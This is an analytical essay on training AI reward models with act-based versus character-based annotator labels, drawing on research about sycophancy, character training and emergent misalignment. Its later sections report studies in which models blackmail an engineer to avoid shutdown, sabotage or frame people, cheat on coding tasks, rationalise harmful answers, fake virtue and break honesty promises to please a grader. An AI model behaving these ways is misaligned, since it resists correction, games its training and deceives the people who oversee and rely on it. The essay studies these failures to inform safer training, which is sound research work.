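With plenty of data, a reward model trained on act labels would score the better response 0.62 higher on every pair in the example. A model trained on character labels would score the better response 1.73 higher on most pairs, but the worse response 1.10 higher on the misleading fifth. At β = 0.5, act labels multiply the odds of the better response by 3.4, while character labels multiply them by 32 on most pairs and divide them by 9 on the rest. A developer with act labels could also reach a factor of 32 by lowering β to about 0.18, at some risk of exploiting the reward model's other errors. With character labels, lowering β would further reduce the odds of the better response on the misleading fifth.

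The example favors act labels by assuming that their errors are independent. Errors in real preference data tend to cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). If most annotators also misjudged some acts in the same way, the accuracy of act labels would have a ceiling too. Whether act labels or character labels have the lower ceiling is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between medical advice and apologies.

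Shared bias on a fifth of pairs is a plausible assumption, at least for some prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate responses made the assistant more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the formula predicts. However, these reward models weren't trained on character labels, so ordinary preference questions already have this problem.

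Shapira and colleagues also show that the reward depends on the average log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), across pairs of agreeing and correcting responses, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing one. Counting how often annotators favor agreement therefore isn't enough to predict the reward. If p is 60 percent in nine pairs out of ten but 1 percent in the tenth, the average is about −0.1 and the reward slightly favors correction. Near-unanimous rejection of blatant lies could therefore offset a mild preference for warmth.

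*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of a shared bias in ratings of an AI's character. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In a second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed either to justify what they had done or to treat it as morally unacceptable. Participants rated the AI on six moral qualities, including truthfulness and integrity. When the AI took the user's side, the ratings were 6 percent higher in the first experiment and 9 percent higher in the second.

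This shows that flattery can improve an AI's apparent character, but not that character questions are more vulnerable to it than other questions, since ratings of response quality also rose by 9 percent in both experiments. Participants were also rating an AI that had just defended or criticized them, which annotators rarely do. In the second experiment, the comparison chatbot condemned everything, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of unfair criticism.

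### How much text a character judgment needs

An annotator can tell from one response whether an email contains a false statement, but character is harder to judge that way because it is supposed to hold across situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything a speaker writes, and adds that the situation also affects what they write. A curt reply might come from a cold assistant or from a kind one that the user had asked to be brief.

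A true statement is also much weaker evidence about an assistant's character than a lie, because a dishonest assistant would often have made it too. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* cites a finding by Rothbart and Park that people think it takes many instances to confirm that someone is honest and few to disconfirm it. So when neither response contains anything bad, the annotator has little besides manner to judge by.

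A developer could have annotators judge whole conversations instead. The label's meaning would then depend on how people combine several facts about someone. *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character* (2024), which reports five studies with 720 participants in total, found that people roughly average everything relevant they know. Participants considered honesty, helpfulness, compassion, loyalty and responsibility the most important traits. In the Cognitive Science Society's *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, Justin Landy and Alexander Perry describe the average as simple and unweighted. They found no point at which having more of a good trait stopped improving how someone was judged.

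Averaging a response's trait scores allows kindness to make up for dishonesty. Suppose an annotator gives Response A 7 out of 7 for honesty and 2 each for compassion and helpfulness, and gives Response B 2 for honesty and 6 each for compassion and helpfulness. B wins with an average of 4.7 to A's 3.7, even though the annotator noticed the deception.

The same thing can happen over a conversation. Nine responses that each deserve a 6 and one lie that deserves a 1 average 5.5, which is higher than the average for ten honest but plain responses that each deserve a 5. If the lie counted three times as much as any other response, the first average would fall to 4.75 and the honest conversation would score higher. Landy and Adriazola (2026) propose in *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments* that people give negative information more weight, though they say the research on this is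 limited. *Different algorithmic models underlie virtue and vice attribution* suggests that people may use different rules for virtues and vices. A developer would need to know which rule annotators follow before letting them judge conversations, because the rule determines how much, if at all, a single lie lowers the assistant's score.

Longer material also makes the training signal less clear. Suppose two ten-response conversations differ in only one response, and 85 percent of annotators would prefer the better version of that response if they saw it alone. If they instead judge each conversation by the average of its responses, the score gap shrinks to a tenth, from 1.73 to 0.17. With the same amount of noise, only 54 percent would prefer the better conversation. The developer then has to guess which response led to the label. Rewarding all ten equally would reinforce nine that didn't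 affect the label.

Each of these weaker labels would also cost more, since annotators would read about ten times as much text for every verdict. The extra text may also distract them. *The Moral Dilution Effect* describes how irrelevant information can make telling information count for less in judgments of character.

Annotators could judge an assistant's character from its responses to ten unrelated requests instead of from a single response. This would give them better evidence of a stable trait, and it would suit a comparison between two finished models. It would work poorly for reward modeling, because a reward model has to score one response to one prompt. The assistant also keeps changing during training, so a judgment of an earlier version may no longer apply.

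### What a question about character could add

One argument for switching to character labels is that motive and manner matter, and a question about the act can miss them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a business that wants its system prompt, the hidden instructions it gives an assistant, kept secret. If a user asks to see the prompt, the assistant could claim not to have one or say that it can't disclose it. Both answers keep the prompt secret, but the first is a lie. An annotator who checks only whether the assistant followed the business's instructions will rate them equally, while one who considers honesty will rate the lie lower.

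The best reply is that the act question was too narrow. The question "Did the response mislead the user?" also distinguishes the two answers, and annotators can answer it without judging the assistant's character. This reply works for lies and insults, but less well for condescension or grudging help, which are hard to describe as breaking a rule.

The other argument for switching is that character labels might teach an assistant something that carries over to new situations, since nobody can label every request it will get. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) argued that designers should ask how to build a machine that acts well in any situation, instead of which algorithm picks the right action. Marks and colleagues propose a mechanism in *The persona selection model*. On their account, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later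 training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They argue that rewarding a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. They therefore recommend asking about a person who gave that response, "what sort of a person would we think they are?", and not only whether it is the response the developer wants.

Experiments such as *Story Imprinting* (2026) find that traits can spread beyond the training examples. But Marks and colleagues advise developers on how to choose training data and do not test questions for annotators. If they are right, what the model learns depends on which response is rewarded, not on the question that led an annotator to choose it. A truthful refusal teaches the same thing whether annotators chose it because it was right or because it was honest. Asking about character helps only if it leads annotators to choose better responses.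 If it leads them to choose warm but misleading ones, the bad traits of those responses will spread too.

### Displays of virtue, hidden motives and wrong answers

The most serious objection to character labels is that an assistant can earn favorable ones by sounding virtuous. It might say how much it values honesty, apologize for a compromise or praise the user's courage, and then do what it would have done anyway. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training makes any phrase that reliably raises the score more common.

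*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) offers some evidence that how models describe themselves can differ from what they choose. The study gave 24 models a questionnaire about their own altruism and 17 forced choices between a selfish and an altruistic option. On average, the models scored 77.5 percent on the questionnaire and made the altruistic choice 65.6 percent of the time. This 12-point gap is hard to interpret because a rating scale and a set of choices have no common unit. The choices were also framed as advice to a friend, and one item counted swimming out to a drowning stranger as more altruistic than waiting for help, though waiting may be better advice. The weak correlation between the two scores (r = 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66) is better evidence of a mismatch because it doesn't depend on a common unit. But the study doesn't show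 that training on displays of virtue caused the mismatch.

Marks and colleagues worry that if developers train an assistant to sound eager even when users abuse it, the model may infer that the Assistant is frustrated and hiding it, and so become more deceptive in general. This is a prediction of their account, and they say they are unsure how complete that account is.

A defender of character labels can reply that assistants also learn to fake correctness, with confident wording and impressive detail. Developers can also test for displays of virtue directly by taking two responses that do the same thing, adding a profession of good values to one, and telling annotators that the addition should not raise its rating. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) suggests a tougher test for trained systems, in which developers change the incentives or the other participants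 and see whether the good behavior persists. Ghasemi and Crowley haven't run this test, but it would expose an assistant that acts well only when it benefits from doing so.

Character is also difficult to judge because a response may not show the assistant's motives. Using AI models as annotators could make this worse. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models why a doctor might report a colleague's insurance fraud. Compared with human participants, the models attributed more concern for others to the doctor and less self-interest and malice.

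When Wu and Shi asked for open-ended explanations of a similar story about an employee, people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of answers. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, did so in at most 1 percent. This rose to between 55 and 93 percent after the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge. So the model could recognize malice but rarely inferred it unless the story gave a reason to. The human participants may have been too cynical, but the employee is fictional, so there is no true motive to check their answers against. In an earlier study by the same researchers, models also ranked the doctor's character across different versions of the story in the same order as people did. If an AI annotator judges both responses in a pair equally charitably, this won't affect which one it chooses.

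Developers may eventually be able to look for motives inside the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a neural network that control character traits, and monitoring them could reveal a trait that the text conceals. These measurements are still imperfect. When Wu and Shi's story made the doctor and the colleague rivals for a job, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but their measure of it inside the model rose by only 0.03, on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright.

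Finally, an assistant can show good character and still give a wrong answer. It could be patient, modest and sincere while giving the bookkeeper the wrong deadline for recalling the payment. Arguably, the error should lower its character rating, because a responsible assistant would have checked. But annotators need to know the deadline to tell a careful answer from a careless one, and if they know it, they can simply mark the answer wrong. Character labels therefore add little on factual questions and may reward a pleasant manner.

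### Designs that combine the two questions

Developers can ask both questions. In the earlier invented example, five annotators could answer the act question and five others the character question. If errors on the two questions are unrelated, the two majorities will agree on 66 percent of pairs and be right on 93 percent of those. They will disagree on 71 percent of the misleading pairs but only 25 percent of the rest, so the developer can use the disagreements to choose which pairs an expert should review.

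Much of this benefit comes from having more labels. If nine annotators answered only the act question, at least six would agree on 66 percent of pairs, and the majority would be right on 92 percent of those. Asking both questions is mainly useful for finding where a pleasant manner misleads people, and a developer could learn that by paying for both labels on only a sample of pairs.

The developer also has to combine the two labels into one reward. If the developer adds the scores for the bookkeeper's pair, A's lead on the act question and B's lead on character cancel out, and the assistant learns nothing from the pair. Another option is to reject any response that fails the act question and rank the rest by character. This would reject B for its deceptive email and rank A below a response that was both honest and kind. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a similar order for AI agents, with fixed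 constraints applied before any policy based on virtue. But under this design, a mistaken act label can eliminate a good response before anyone considers its character.

Asking annotators for a reason also helps. If someone writes "B seemed nicer", the developer knows the label concerns tone, and a reviewer can check the email. Collecting reasons takes longer, and it works best if they are used only to audit the labels. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained to produce better moral arguments. The model argued about dilemmas, judged its own arguments against each other and trained on the results. It became more decisive but also more pliable, and the researchers concluded that training can improve consistency without improving moral judgment. Human reviewers might do better than a model grading itself, but they too can mistake a fluent argument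 for a sound one.

The remaining option is to rate named traits separately. Developers already do something like this with AI annotators. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes a method in which a model writes requests relevant to a chosen trait, responds to them, and ranks its responses by how well they fit the trait. Ghasemi and Crowley would go further by giving each virtue its own component of the reward, so that conflicts between virtues stay visible.

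For the bookkeeper's pair, separate ratings would show that B scored 2 for honesty and 6 for compassion. The developer could then require at least a 5 for honesty before compassion counts. With a single question about character, each annotator makes that trade-off privately, probably by averaging. Separate ratings let the developer make it openly, so other people can examine and criticize it. But they cost more to collect, and the developer still has to combine them into a single ranking if the training method needs one.

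Separate ratings protect against averaging but not against the halo effect, since an annotator who likes B may rate its honesty a 5. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports three studies in which people judged someone's moral character more favorably when that person had mimicked them or shared their preferences. Information about the person's moral conduct reduced this bias, and in some cases eliminated it. A developer might therefore reduce the halo effect by having annotators judge the act first, marking every false statement in the email, and then use those marks as evidence when they rate the assistant's honesty.

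## What training on traits and principles has done to models

Several teams have trained models on material about character, but very little of it came from human annotators. Usually an AI judge compared responses using written principles, or an AI wrote conversations and documents for the model to learn from. A search found no experiment that had the same people judge the same responses on both right action and character, then trained a matched model on each set of labels. The existing experiments can still show whether a trait taught in one setting appears in others, and the hope that it will is one of the main reasons to want character labels.

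### Specific traits and the good of humanity

Kundu, Bai and colleagues came close to a matched comparison in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They wanted to discourage five traits in a model's responses: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of its own. An AI judge chose the better response in each pair using short principles about the relevant trait, and the team trained a reward model on these choices. The judge then labeled the same pairs again using principles about the good of humanity, and the team trained a second reward model on those labels. Human annotators didn't label either set.

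The researchers checked how often each reward model scored a safe answer above a risky one. On nine sets of questions about the five traits and closely related ones, the model trained on trait principles did slightly better. The model trained on general principles nearly matched it on some traits, but on questions about identity it preferred the safe answer only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model trained on general principles did better on two broader tests of harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness. So the trait principles helped most with the traits they named. A developer who asks annotators only about honesty and compassion could likewise miss a reckless response.

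This didn't test judgments of character against judgments of acts, though. The general list included a question about character (which response "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer), but also questions about consequences, such as which response was less risky for the human race.

Kundu and colleagues also trained assistants on the general principles. When they added human labels for helpfulness, crowdworkers found the assistant about as helpful as one trained on more specific principles about harm, and nearly as harmless. Without those labels, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps. A model that predicted harmfulness scores still rated it the most harmless of the three, but crowdworkers, whom the team had told to penalize evasive answers, came to like it less. These results suggest that an assistant can satisfy a principle about caring for humanity by saying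 very little.

Evasiveness also complicates the tests of traits, which mostly measure what the assistants say about themselves. When the researchers asked the assistants whether they would say something expressing a desire for power, the assistants tended to answer "no". But they gave the same answer to statements about politics, religion and ethics, because they had stopped expressing opinions. Some of the reassuring answers may therefore reflect reticence rather than a change in how the assistants would act.

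### Teaching a model a persona

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three small open models to take on 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, a deliberately malicious one, and a "flourishing" one that puts humanity first. For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered requests while following these statements, and the small model answered the same requests without them. The small model was then trained to prefer the larger model's answers. These always counted as better, so no person or AI judge compared the two. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, held 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on both.

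The same statements had similar effects on all three models. The average rank correlation between the models' preferences among about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona.

To test whether a persona would last, the team began conversations with an answer from the original model, in its usual manner, then had the trained model continue. A classifier guessed the persona from the continuation. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only on the larger model's answers, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models also trained on their own writing.

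The personas clearly lasted, but a classifier can identify most of them by style alone. A sarcastic assistant and a loving one are easy to tell apart even if both would tell the same lie. Maiya and colleagues say their method changes manner more than content. In their example, several personas decline to help a user buy steroids, each in its own voice. They used AI models to judge the results, which they recommend checking with human raters.

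One result suggests that training a model to be candid doesn't make it more accurate. The flourishing persona's description includes telling hard truths. After training on that persona, Qwen 2.5's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 percent. Llama 3.1's score fell 3 points, and Gemma 3's hardly changed. The team describes only the malicious persona's losses as notable, but Qwen's drop of almost 7 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

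### The same act, with and without reasons

The most useful evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional dilemmas, some of Anthropic's Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, did this or something similar, such as sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then tried to reduce the rate by training it further on AI-written conversations.

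The obvious fix was to train on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. An AI judge removed any conversation in which it didn't. For a second dataset, the researchers generated the AI's responses with extra instructions about values such as honesty and transparency, then deleted the instructions before training. In these responses the AI again always behaved well, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. In a third dataset, the AI advised users who faced dilemmas, rather than facing one itself.

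| Added training data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

An annotator asked only whether the AI did anything wrong would give the first two datasets the same label. Yet training on one reduced misaligned actions by 7 points, and training on the other reduced them by about 19. This is good evidence that judging only the act can miss something that matters for training.

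This result also bears on the worry that a model trained on displays of virtue will learn only to appear virtuous. The tests measured the model's actions, and those improved. However, the training data always paired expressions of good values with good behavior. Annotators who reward a sympathetic response that includes a deceptive email would be teaching the model to pair those expressions with bad behavior.

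The second dataset didn't quite add character, either. The most effective instructions told the AI to think carefully, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and stay within established rules. A developer could select responses that follow these instructions by asking "Does the response explain why the act would be wrong?", which requires assessing the reasoning in the response without judging the assistant itself.

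Ordinary preference data may be a poor guide to these dilemmas. The researchers also tried selecting conversations with the reward model from Claude's regular training, and this worked even worse than checking only for bad behavior. They think the reward model's scores poorly reflected how an AI should behave in such dilemmas.

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, but the change of setting alone doesn't explain this. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 percent, close to the rate before training.

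Scores on the dilemmas could also be misleading, because the team had written the first two datasets to resemble those dilemmas. On separate automated audits, training on test-like cases didn't reduce misaligned behavior, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such cases, though the two models differ in other ways.

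In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on AI-written documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, then on a small set of general conversations. The material about character contained no sample conversations, and the stories didn't focus on blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior.

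So a description of a character can change what a model does in situations the description never mentions. That is encouraging for character training, but less so for character labels. A label records only which response won, without the long explanation a document can give of what honesty requires and why.

### Where character training falls short

Others at Anthropic are less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The post sets out research plans and doesn't report an experiment, but the claim deserves some weight because Lindsey's team investigates cases in which Claude has misbehaved, including attacks on real systems.

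Two findings by Kutasov and colleagues fit this view. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Some of what the models learned seems to be tied to a character called Claude, which they don't always play.

The effects of character training also have to last through later training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when later rewards contradict the character training. They used AI-written documents, sample answers and an AI judge to teach the open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

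In one experiment, the team rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised in a particular way. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of these requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model under the same rewards. After 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. A model whose constitution left out the rule about harm resisted about as well, so the resistance didn't come from that rule. In a second experiment, the models could pass coding tasks by cheating, and character training didn't stop them from learning to do so.

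Character training did change how the models justified themselves. The trained models reasoned before 92 percent of their harmful answers that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent for the original model. Annotators who saw such reasoning might take the attention to rules as a sign of conscience, when it was an excuse.

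Khursheed and colleagues also compared a constitution of bare rules with one that derived the rules from a deeper value, and found little difference. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasons matter, but the deeper value was support for America, which is an odd reason to avoid harm. Their main test was also whether the model could withstand contrary rewards, while Kutasov and colleagues mostly tested how models handled new situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating. Better character labels probably wouldn't stop this either if an assistant's coding tasks rewarded cheating.

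### What models learn from bad acts

A model can also acquire a character from data that don't describe one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but the data presented it as educational. Nothing in the educational version suggested that the assistant meant harm, so the model seems to have responded to the apparent motive, as people did in the wallet experiment.

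Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training models on bad advice written by AI, on subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and annotators are more likely to miss subtle errors.

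Those models learned by imitating complete answers. In a further experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own answers, and an AI grader that judged only accuracy rewarded the inaccurate ones. This setup is closer to training on preference data, which also reach the assistant only as a score. Rewarding wrong answers again led to broad misalignment in many of the subjects tested.

Wang and colleagues also examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into patterns people can often interpret. Strengthening one pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned from its training text how a certain kind of bad character talks, and that the wrong advice brought this character out.

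This supports the claim by Marks and colleagues that rewarding a response makes the assistant more like someone who would give it, even when the grader judges only the act.

It is less clear how much of this would happen with ordinary preference data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an objection by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for a full training run. When Wang and colleagues used natural data from people, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Scattered mistakes by annotators probably wouldn't have the same effect as 6,000 consistently bad answers. A bias that annotators share is more worrying because they would keep rewarding the same fault.

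*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell in all four model families trained on insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, with some test questions eliciting much more misalignment than others.

That unevenness makes it hard for a developer to know when the problem is fixed. Wang and colleagues report that training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model trained on 10,000 harmless examples passed the standard test and still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the context resembled its earlier training. Screening the data first isn't a complete safeguard either, because data that pass screening can still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso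 and colleagues (October 2026) and *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* both report.

### Siding with the grader

A model might learn to work out what its grader rewards instead of taking on any particular character. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

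If the prompt stated the grader's wishes, a capable model might recognize the test and adjust its behavior. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on AI-written documents that made opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

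The early version of o3 broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. On 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also shifted more towards what the grader rewards on average, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Training a model to cheat seems to have a similar effect. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 points, and versions trained to cheat shifted by 86.

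The graders in this research were automated, so the numbers don't measure how often an assistant trained on human labels would become reward-seeking. If one did, neither kind of label would reveal the problem. Suppose one assistant writes the bookkeeper an honest email because it aims to keep the employer properly informed, and another writes the same email because it expects annotators to prefer honesty. Annotators would give both emails the same label, whether they were judging the act or the character. The character question at least concerns motive, which is where the two assistants differ, but annotators can't tell the motive from the text.

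If the labels were always right, training would favor neither assistant, but a bias that annotators share favors the reward-seeking one. In the earlier invented example, most annotators chose the worse response on a fifth of the pairs when they judged character. With unlimited annotators, an assistant that always gave the better response would win 80 percent of those comparisons, while one that gave whatever annotators preferred would win them all. Independent random errors create no such advantage because an assistant can't predict them. Questions about character and questions about right action can both produce shared errors.

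The usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied examples. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new examples too. It may also do well on tests of its character, as long as it expects them to be graded.
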